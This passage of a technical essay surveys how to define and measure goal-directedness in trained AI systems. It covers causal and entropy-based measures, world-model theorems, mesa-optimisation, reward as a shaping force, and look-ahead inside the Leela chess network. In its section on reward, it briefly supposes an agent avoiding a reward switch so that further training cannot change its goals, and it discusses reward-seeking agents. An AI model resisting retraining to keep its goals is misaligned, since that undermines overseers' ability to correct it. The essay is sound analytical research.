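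MacDermott and colleagues regard this kind of dependence as a flaw in the definition, because one can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent if the location of the cheese counts as a mechanism, but not if it counts as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. Their objection to the formalism is fair, but the experiment is still informative if the experimenter states what changed and how the system could have found out.

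*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof concerns agents that know which change has occurred and have to respond without retraining. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions from the first day, without experimenting on patients, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

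The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. For example, an agent might bet on whether the cheese is on the left or the right, when it is naturally on the right with probability 0.9. The experimenter announces that, with probability $r$, someone will move the cheese to the left. The chance that it is on the right is then $0.9(1-r)$, so the best bet switches from right to left when $r$ passes 4/9. An observer who sees the agent switch at that point can calculate the original probability of 0.9. Richens and Everitt show that enough such experiments reveal every causal relation that bears on the agent's utility, including relations between variables the agent never observes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

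The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones. It applies only if the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment and its decisions do not affect the environment. It therefore covers diagnosis and classification, but not walking along a corridor.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The observer gives the agent either-or goals as part of its input. On the ice, for instance, the goal could be to press one button and then slip in at least a certain number of the next 100 moves, or to press another button and then slip in fewer. The agent's first press shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve. With a slip probability of 0.25, a competent agent switches buttons when the threshold is around 25.

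The accuracy of the recovered model depends on how long a sequence of subgoals the agent can handle ($n$) and on its failure rate relative to the best possible agent ($\delta$). If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that handles 101 subgoals with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate of a probability of 0.75 is off by at most 0.065, compared with at most 0.20 for an agent that handles only 11. An agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy places no useful limit on these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and agents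 that see only part of their environment. It also shows that a much smaller range of goals is enough.

These theorems are about the information in a policy. They do not show that the system uses that information for internal search, and they do not apply to an agent that has passed only one or two tests. The corridor agent that copes with swapped controls may have memorised two rules and a way to choose between them.

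Knowing that a system has a world model isn't enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on how it could behave in environments where nobody has observed it. The bounds mark the limit of what an observer can predict from behaviour alone.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

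The causal definition gives a yes or no answer, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' measure comes in degrees. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), records how much a utility function helps to predict a system's choices.

The calculation has to allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. For every expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. This gives a family of models of behaviour, one for each level of competence. The score compares the best of these models with random guessing:

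$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{observations}) - \log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

$\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi'$ ranges over the family of models, the sum runs over all the system's decisions $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options in each. When there is only one decision, the models take the form

$$\pi'(d) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d']}}$$

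where $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and a very high $\beta$ means that the system nearly always chooses the best option.

For their mouse that sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting model has $\beta = \ln 2$ and matches the 80% exactly, which gives the score of 0.19:

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

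Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the score, because MacDermott and colleagues fit $\beta$ afresh each time. If they had fixed $\beta$ at 1, doubling all the utilities would have improved the average log probability for a mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, although its behaviour was the same.

A system that chooses at random scores 0 for every utility function, and any system scores 0 for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect. The maximum score is the natural logarithm of the number of options, added up over all decisions, so it is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 6.9 for ten such choices. A system reaches the maximum if there is only one optimal policy and the system follows it.

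MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through certain nearer ones, its score for the nearer outcomes is at least as high as its score for the distant one. An evaluator who suspects a long-term plan can therefore find some of the evidence in the near future. For the same reason, a high score does not distinguish a means from an end. Kenton and colleagues' procedure does so by cutting the link between them.

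The corridor shows what the measure can and can't tell apart. Shorten it to three squares, so that a single move from the middle reaches an end, and put the coin on the left and the right equally often. For the goal of reaching the coin, each model assigns some probability $c$ to moving towards it. A policy that always moves right does so in half the runs, so the average log probability is

$$\tfrac12 \ln c + \tfrac12 \ln(1-c)$$

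This is highest at $c = 0.5$, which is no better than guessing, so the policy scores 0 for the coin. It scores the maximum of 0.69 for the goal of reaching the right end.

The measure has correctly identified which of the two goals fits the behaviour, but a mechanism stuck on *right* would get the same scores. The experimenter can distinguish a stuck mechanism from a system that pursues the right end only by changing what the actions do. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their measure to behaviour under such interventions might help, but leave this to future work.

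To run the combined test in the short corridor, the experimenter swaps the controls in half the runs and turns on a light whenever they are swapped. A system that pursues the right end, and has had the chance to learn what the light means, presses *left* when the light is on and still scores 0.69. A mechanism that always presses *right* reaches the right end in only half the runs, so its score falls to 0.

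Even a system that had reliably sought the right end could score 0 in this test if the light never came on in training, because it would have had no way to know what to do. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* makes a related point about poker, where the best player at the table may still lose through bad luck. A high score isn't conclusive either, because a system could earn it with two memorised rules. Testing the system with changes it did not meet in training, such as a blocked passage with a detour around it, would give stronger evidence, provided that it can observe them.

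### Experiments in a gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff that runs along the top row. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind also blows the agent up one square. The goal square gives a reward of 10, the cliff squares give −10, and every other square gives −1.

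They calculated one score for this reward function and another for the best-fitting utility function, which they searched for with a small neural network. In one experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy but took some of its actions at random. Both scores fell towards 0 as the share of random actions rose. Between 10% and 50% random actions, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the score for the best-fitting utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

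The score for the actual reward is surprisingly low at 10%, given that a fully optimal policy scored 37.8. A likely reason is that the models in the family assign lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score depends on the assumed pattern of errors as well as on the goal.

In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored the optimal policy for each version.

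| Length of goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They explain the drop in the middle column by saying that more policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. However, the score rises slightly again at four squares. The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policies always head for the nearest goal squares, so they look like the policies of an agent that wants only those squares.

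This is a problem for measuring a reward-result gap, because these policies were optimal for the actual reward, yet the measure scored a narrower goal higher. When the goal was one square, the search also failed to find a utility function that fitted as well as the true reward, so its scores are only lower bounds.

The choice of variables can distort the result further. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions, so even the stuck mechanism counts as fully goal-directed towards pressing *right*. A system may also pursue something that nobody thought to include among the variables. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence for goals, and note that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals. They also warn that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves differ and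 lead to different parts of the environment. Computing a score requires running various policies in the environment and may be impractical for large systems.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every way of behaving in that grid scores 0, so a determined search gets the same score as aimless wandering. This is less damaging if the score is read as a measure of the evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese, because its behaviour in a grid without cheese provides no such evidence.

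Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and an observer can always add another detail to the description of its goal. The preference for the nearest squares in CliffWorld is a small example of this. They also point out that the method assumes a single agent in a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away from it may be bluffing, and an observer has to work out what each mouse expects of the other, which soon becomes intractable.

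### Alternative measures

Xu and Rivera measure goal-directedness without naming a goal, by comparing policies that solve random reward functions with random policies. If their classifier gives a policy a 90% chance of having come from a reward function, its goal-directedness is $0.9/0.1 = 9$. In a stricter version, only a few transitions carry reward. This is meant to exclude convoluted reward functions that fit a policy only because they specify a reward for every move.

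The results depend on how one draws the random rewards. The short corridor has four deterministic policies: always right, always left, towards the coin, and away from it. If every combination of coin position and move gets its own random reward, each policy is optimal a quarter of the time, so all four have a ratio of 1 and the measure can't distinguish them. If the reward depends only on where the agent ends up, and not on where the coin is, "always right" and "always left" each have a ratio of 2. The policy that follows the coin has a ratio of 0, so the agent that always finds the coin looks like the least goal-directed of the four.

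In tests on a language model, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the network's internal activations instead. Rajcic and Søgaard question this approach. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave another classifier the networks' raw weights, but it could not tell which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion because the networks were tiny and only sorted points into two groups. Failing to read the weights also does not show that the activations are uninformative.

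*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a weakness of earlier measures by separating effort from ability. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. An agent scores 1 if it does its best, even if its best is poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents a method for judging after an event whether an agent brought about an outcome intentionally. The evaluator calculates an agency score and an "intention quotient" for what happened. If these are inconclusive, the evaluator generates a fixed number of similar scenarios, calculates both scores for each, and averages the results. The method uses some counterfactuals without retraining the agent, but similar scenarios may not include the changes that would reveal a different goal.

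*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests the model's behaviour and also examines its internal representations. Internal evidence could help with the stuck mechanism in particular, because a device that can only output *right* should differ internally from a system that works out how to reach the right end, even when the two behave identically.

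## Whether some trained systems optimise nothing

A program that works out how to reach the right end is optimising something, but a device stuck on *right* is not. There are several arguments that many trained systems are more like the device, though most prove less than they seem to. Researchers have begun to look inside game-playing networks for signs of search.

### Optimised without optimising

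Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what training or design optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. Every trained system has a purpose, because a learning algorithm selected it for low error or high reward. It has a goal only if it is an optimiser, which they define as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it.

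A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible tools for one that would, but the cap itself runs no algorithm. Similarly, training reduces the errors of an image classifier, but Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks don't in general optimise anything themselves. They give plants as a biological example, since plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected but don't try to achieve anything. On their account, human brains do run optimisation algorithms, but with their own objectives. People who decide not to have children may be pursuing those objectives well while doing badly by evolution's standard.

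A definition based only on effects would lose this distinction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a forum post, discusses one such definition, under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better met than it would be if the system didn't exist or were randomly scrambled. A bottle cap would count as optimising for keeping water in the bottle, because without it the water would spill or evaporate. One could exclude the cap because its behaviour is simple enough to explain without a goal, but this wouldn't exclude the human liver, which is very hard to describe mechanically. A person without a working liver couldn't earn money, so the definition implies that the liver optimises its owner's bank balance.

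The post also discusses the opposite error, where the definition excludes an optimiser. It draws on Frankfurt cases, philosophical thought experiments about people who seem responsible for an act even though they could not have done otherwise. In a corridor version, a second robot would fetch the coin if the first one failed. The first robot then makes no difference to the result, even if it carefully plans every step.

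The best reply to the bottle cap argument is that the example is sound but search may be the wrong test. A small feedforward network, which passes information through its layers only once, has no obvious room for explicit search, but it can still learn to head for the nearest key in a simple game. If it did so from any starting point and around any obstacle, a wrong goal would be as dangerous in this network as in a planner. A bottle cap does not adapt in this way, since it comes off when somebody twists it. Humans may also fail the search test, since the brain presumably has no part that stores an explicit objective for the rest to maximise.

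Hubinger and colleagues allow for this reply. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Evan Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define".

Even simple systems are hard to classify as optimisers or non-optimisers. An image classifier usually calculates a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Under a loose reading of the criterion, this counts as a search through possible outputs. Requiring the scores to depend on each output's predicted consequences, as a planner's do, would exclude the classifier, because its scores depend only on the image.

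Storing results can turn an optimiser into a lookup table without changing its moves. Suppose a program searches every plan for the corridor once, records the best move for each square, and afterwards only looks moves up. If the coin's position changes, the table will be out of date, but a program that still searches can find a new route.

### Objectives that fit any behaviour

Saying that a system optimises whatever its behaviour maximises doesn't answer these questions, because every system's behaviour maximises something. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an objective that equals 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. A bottle cap maximises this objective perfectly, but we learn nothing about the bottle cap from that.

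The existence argument by Leike and colleagues gives a formal construction of a reward function from a set of rewarded histories. The argument does not require the behaviour to be what the user wants. If the only rewarded histories are those that some pointless policy would produce, that policy is optimal for the resulting reward function.

The reward has to depend on the whole history, not just on the latest move. Suppose a corridor run ends when the agent reaches square 5, and the reward is 1 for every move that the always-right policy would make. That policy earns $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ before the run ends. An agent that steps right, then left, then right again, and continues like this forever, earns much more:

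$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

So the policy of always moving right isn't optimal for this reward. If the reward instead stops permanently the first time the agent departs from that policy, the pacing agent earns only 1, and always moving right is optimal.

Trivial objectives also undermine an old argument that advanced AI systems will have goals. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, which leaves them where they started but three pennies poorer. In coherence arguments, such cases show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept guaranteed losses.

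A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. In an old argument based on this theorem, a very intelligent system would remove any inconsistency that others could exploit, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

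The last step doesn't follow, because the theorem doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. If an outcome can be an entire history, the fruit trader may prefer histories in which it trades in a circle, and by that standard it has lost nothing. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else.

The theorem does provide a short description of an agent's choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but ten utilities determine the agent's choice in every pair, and also its choices between gambles on those outcomes. The description is no longer short when the outcomes are whole histories. A corridor run of ten moves has 1,024 possible sequences, so a utility function over sequences could need 1,024 numbers to describe a run that can be written down in ten words.

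*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) replies to Rohin Shah and others who reject the old argument. Grace uses "goal-directed behaviour" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The claim in the title is weaker than the old argument, since a force towards such behaviour need not always prevail.

Training is one plausible source of such a force. When developers grade a system by the outcomes it reaches, policies that go round in circles score badly. In the corridor, a detour on the way to the coin reduces the return from 0.9 to 0.73. Training would probably eliminate an agent with an elaborate preference for circular histories. However, this reply depends on facts about training, not on the theorem. It also doesn't rule out the stuck device, which never wasted a step in training.

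Some goals predict a system's behaviour better than the available rules do, so the trivial objective doesn't make all goal-based descriptions equally empty. The comparison by Orseau and colleagues measures this difference in prediction. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that really is an optimiser to be more likely to have a meaningful behavioural objective.

### Reward as a shaping force

Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximise its reward. This is a reasonable description of the learning algorithm, but it may be wrong about the policy that the algorithm produces. In a basic policy-gradient method, the reward enters through a single number:

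$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size and $G$ is the return of the run. The gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that makes the chosen actions more probable. The return determines how far the parameters move in that direction.

Suppose the corridor policy has one parameter and moves right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start $\theta$ is 0, so both moves are equally likely, and each move to the right contributes 0.5 to the sum. After two moves to the right and a return of 0.9, a step size of 1 raises $\theta$ to 0.9 and the probability of moving right to 0.71. The coin doesn't appear in this calculation, so the update would have been identical if the designers had rewarded reaching square 5 instead.

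On this argument, reward strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions, without making reward itself the target. To test a particular agent, a reward optimiser can be defined as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. In the corridor, developers could remove the reward for the coin and add a switch that writes a 1 into the memory cell where the reward is stored. A reward optimiser that knew about both changes would go to the switch. An agent trained only on coins would have no reinforced tendency to go there.

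Such an agent might avoid the switch even if it could predict what the switch does. Further training on the switch's output would turn it into an agent that presses switches and leaves coins alone, so if it wants coins, it has a reason to avoid the switch.

Selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, contrary to a common objection, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. In the original corridor, this includes touching the coin and reaching the right end. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but few people pursue fitness as such.

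This answer weakens the objection but does not show that reward optimisers are unlikely. Reward itself is also one of the targets that fit the training, and it may have an advantage when the training tasks are varied. If a system has to solve mazes in one task and write poems in another, reward may be all that success in the two tasks has in common. Language models may also know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which makes the question harder for them than for the corridor agent.

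The choice of algorithm matters too. Value iteration, which keeps an estimate for every state and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours, reaches an optimal policy under suitable conditions. The corridor has only ten combinations of position and layout, so value iteration could cover them all and find the coin at either end. An agent in the real world can't try everything, partly because some experiments would destroy it.

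Some systems maximise reward directly while they run. A commenter on *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, another forum post, cites AIXI, an uncomputable theoretical agent, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves and favours those that turn out well. The commenter contrasts this direct optimisation with amortised optimisation, in which a network learns shortcuts in advance. AlphaGo-style systems combine the two, because the network guides the search and then learns from the results.

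Even if the argument about reward succeeds, it doesn't show that trained systems optimise nothing. A policy that training has shaped to collect coins may search for coins as resourcefully as a reward optimiser would search for reward. The argument gives a reason to expect reward-result gaps, but unlike the bottle cap example, it doesn't give a reason to doubt that the system has a goal.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

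Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a neural network with tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network considers future moves when the search is removed. It reports that the network alone reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with a single pass through its 15 layers. The network could play this well by using a large collection of heuristics, such as favouring knight moves that attack two pieces at once, or by working out what will happen next.

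Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where heuristics would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and removed those that a smaller version of Leela could solve. They also removed those that Leela itself got wrong, because there would be no reason to expect the network to represent the correct continuation. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns.

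Leela keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the values for h4 influence the choice of the knight move. They used activation patching:

1. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.
2. They ran Leela on the changed position and stored its internal values.
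3. They ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the values for one square in one layer with the stored ones.
4. They measured how much this reduced the log odds of the correct move.

In layer 10, replacing the values for the third move's destination reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55. So the network stores information that matters for its current move on a square where a piece will land two turns later.

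The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that passes this information back. Leela, a transformer, uses attention heads to transfer information between squares, and each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. Setting this head's weight from the third move's destination to the first move's destination to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A simple classifier using the network's internal values could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

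The methods have different weaknesses but give consistent results. A classifier can find information that the network never uses, but the two interventions show that this information affects the output. The results apply only to the selected puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

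Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a destination and found large differences between the groups. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the player's next move went elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. For longer puzzles, Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a classifier predicted the seventh with low accuracy. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, seems to be close to the network's limit.

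Search requires comparing alternatives, not just following a single line of play, so Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative sequence of moves. Altering the squares that mattered for one sequence often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it had evaluated both. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that the network compares candidates, but they don't identify an objective that it uses to compare them.

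Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. The correct move often ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, about 46% of which ended in checkmate.

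Look-ahead in these puzzles worked much as it did in the solved ones. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and a classifier could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In a subset where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move was still ranked first just before the final layer, removing the single attention weight displaced that move from first place in 29.9% of cases.

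Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the result. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead of a forcing one. To test their suspicion, they took a measure of the opponent's threats from an older chess program and used it to find the direction in Leela's internal values that made the network favour moves reducing those threats. They then pushed the values the opposite way, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles at the best layer.

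This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, since random directions helped much less, but it is weaker evidence that caution fully explains them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same intervention but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles whose solution no layer had ranked first, so the intervention did more than restore moves that earlier layers had favoured. Pushing the network towards bolder play will generally help with puzzles, because their solutions are often sacrifices.

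Sandmann and colleagues then checked whether the training objective was the cause. Leela's move probabilities are trained to match how often the tree search visits each move, so they ran this search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits, so training on these positions would have taught the network the right answer. The positions were probably absent from training, and the network seems to have carried over to them a caution that usually worked in training but fails here.

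This resembles a reward-result gap, with the search results in place of a training reward. Someone who saw only the network's behaviour might wrongly conclude that it had overlooked the mate or valued safety more than winning, while someone who examined only the look-ahead might wrongly predict the winning move. When the researchers gave the network the positions after each move, its own estimate of the outcome favoured the correct move in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. The network can therefore recognise the better position, but that ability doesn't determine its choice of move.

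The complete engine does use the estimates to choose moves. Its tree search examines the positions that various moves lead to and favours moves with better predicted outcomes. With enough search, it solves the forgotten puzzles. It clearly meets the criterion of internal search, whereas the network on its own has look-ahead and some sensitivity to alternatives, but no known objective for comparing them.

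Evidence from other systems is mixed. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies, from 2025 and 2026, that found planning circuits inside networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. These circuits affected the networks' behaviour. Sandmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which networks did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. Success at a task that seems to require an algorithm therefore doesn't show that a network contains one.

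### Goals and the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard would object to settling the question either by observing a system's behaviour or by examining its internals. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Besides the grid without cheese, they imagine a grid in which every route leads the mouse into a black hole. Wandering at random and pursuing the black hole then have the same result, and they argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model.

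As with the missing cheese, this is only a bad experiment, because the mouse's choices don't affect the result. If the experimenter added a way out, a mouse that wanted to escape would behave differently from one that wanted to reach the black hole.

Their objection to internal evidence is that different systems can pursue the same goal by completely different means, so a classifier trained to recognise goals in some networks might fail on others. This is a serious problem for building a general goal detector, but less of one for the chess experiments, which changed specific values inside one network and measured the effect on its moves. The findings from those experiments may not apply to other networks, however. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela but tested the causes in only one.

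In another example, a mouse looks for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the environment partly defines a goal, so the goal need not be encoded entirely in the agent. Another description is that the mouse's internal objective is yellow things and its apparent goal is cheese, which are equivalent until another yellow object, such as a lemon, is present. The two accounts answer different questions, and an experiment with a lemon would give an objective result.

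Their strongest evidence is a 2024 study of mice whose brain activity tracked progress through the steps of a task. On their reading, the mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. If so, a system could reliably pursue goals even if a search for a stored objective would find nothing. This counts against requiring a represented objective, as Hubinger and colleagues do, but not against there being facts about how the system works.

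Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing systems in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them. This avoids some arguments about definitions, but simulations show only what happens in the simulated situations. Predicting behaviour beyond those situations requires an assumption about what will stay the same, and that the system has a certain goal is one such assumption.

Chess also illustrates their objection about the precision of goals. "Win the game", "win without taking risks" and "choose the moves that the search would choose" all fit most of Leela's play. But the third move's square affects the first move whichever of these descriptions an observer prefers.

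### Verdicts on four systems

The behavioural and causal criteria from earlier and the structural criterion of internal search give different verdicts on some systems.

| System | Behavioural: does a goal predict it better? | Causal: would it adapt? | Structural: does it search internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottle cap** | no | no | no |
| **Thermostat** | borderline | no, unless one includes its designers | no |
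| **Game-playing policy network** | yes, for a strong player | generally not after training | unclear; Leela has look-ahead but no known objective for comparing moves |
| **Explicit planner** | yes, if it plans well and the observer considers the right goal | yes, if its model of the world is kept up to date | yes |

The bottle cap fails all three, provided that the observer's list of rules favours simple ones such as "stay where you are".

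The thermostat's rule is about as simple as its supposed goal, so the behavioural test is inconclusive. It fails the causal test because it would not adapt to a rewired heater. Structurally, its temperature setting is something like an objective, but the thermostat does not search, because it never compares the results of heating and not heating.

The criteria disagree most about the policy network. As with AlphaGo, the goal of winning describes a strong network's moves concisely, but if the rules of chess changed, the frozen network would generally keep playing by the old ones. The verdict under the structural criterion may change as researchers learn more about how such networks choose between lines of play.

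An explicit planner contains search by design. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a network built to estimate the value of each action by tree search over an internal representation of states. The causal criterion can miss a planner whose model of the world is fixed. If knights began to move differently, a chess engine with the rules written into its code would continue to search under the old rules. It would fail to adapt, but it would still be an optimiser by the structural criterion.

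## Finding the cause of the gap

Two agents can show the same reward-result gap for different reasons, and Leike and colleagues list many of them. The rewards may be too sparse, poorly shaped or of the wrong size. Badly chosen settings may stall training, or the agent may explore too little. After training, the agent's surroundings may change, or an adversary may craft inputs to mislead it. These causes need different remedies, and a developer can often tell them apart by comparing the agent's return with the best possible return, first in training and then in the new situation.

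### Signs of each cause

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| **Sparse reward** | The agent has hardly ever received a reward and still acts much as it did at the start. |
| **Badly scaled reward** | Multiplying every reward by the same number changes what the agent learns. |
| **Stalled training** | The agent regularly earns some reward, but its return stops improving until somebody changes the learning settings. |
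| **Too little exploration** | The agent has rarely or never tried some actions, and making it try them raises its return. |
| **Changed surroundings** | The return is high in training and low in a whole class of new situations. |
| **Adversarial inputs** | Small, specially chosen changes to the input ruin the return, while random changes of the same size do little. |

The training environment is the place to start, because sparse rewards, bad scaling, stalled training and poor exploration all keep the return low there.

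Suppose the corridor is longer, with the coin 50 squares to the right of the start, and each run lasts 50 moves. An agent that moves at random reaches the coin with probability $2^{-50}$, about once in a quadrillion runs. In all other runs the return is 0, so a basic policy-gradient update, which is scaled by the return, changes nothing. Potential-based shaping would help the agent find the coin, so if adding it solves the problem, the reward was too sparse.

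The scale of the rewards can affect what an agent learns even though it doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose the original corridor has a treat worth 0.1 on square 1 and the coin worth 1 on square 5, and the run ends when the agent reaches either. With the one-parameter policy from the previous section, a first run that goes straight to the treat has a return of 0.09 and lowers the probability of moving right from 0.5 to 0.48, so the agent can still discover the coin. If the developers multiply all rewards by 1,000, the same run lowers that probability to about $10^{-39}$, and in practice the agent will never reach the coin.

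Some gaps are temporary. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld where it earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As the agent became better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. Further training closed this gap, but only because a few trees could always grow back. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

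### How a Bayes-optimal agent can miss the best policy

Exploration can fail even when an agent makes no errors of reasoning. A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability to each way the world might work, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and follows the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose such an agent has two options. The known option pays 0.5 per step. The other is untried and irreversible, so an agent that takes it can never go back. The agent believes that the untried option pays 1 per step with probability 0.4 and otherwise pays nothing. In fact, it pays 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady payment is worth ten times the amount per step, so the agent compares

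$$\text{known: } 0.5 \times 10 = 5 \qquad \text{untried: } 0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 4$$

The agent chooses the known option and receives 0.5, as it expected. It learns nothing about the other option, so it makes the same comparison at every later step. It never takes the option that is really worth 10, and its regret is 5.

If the agent could go back after one step, trying the option would be worth $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 6.7$, and the agent would try it immediately. Even then, an agent that gave the high payment a probability below about 9% would not try it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 1%, because a more patient agent has longer to benefit from what it learns.

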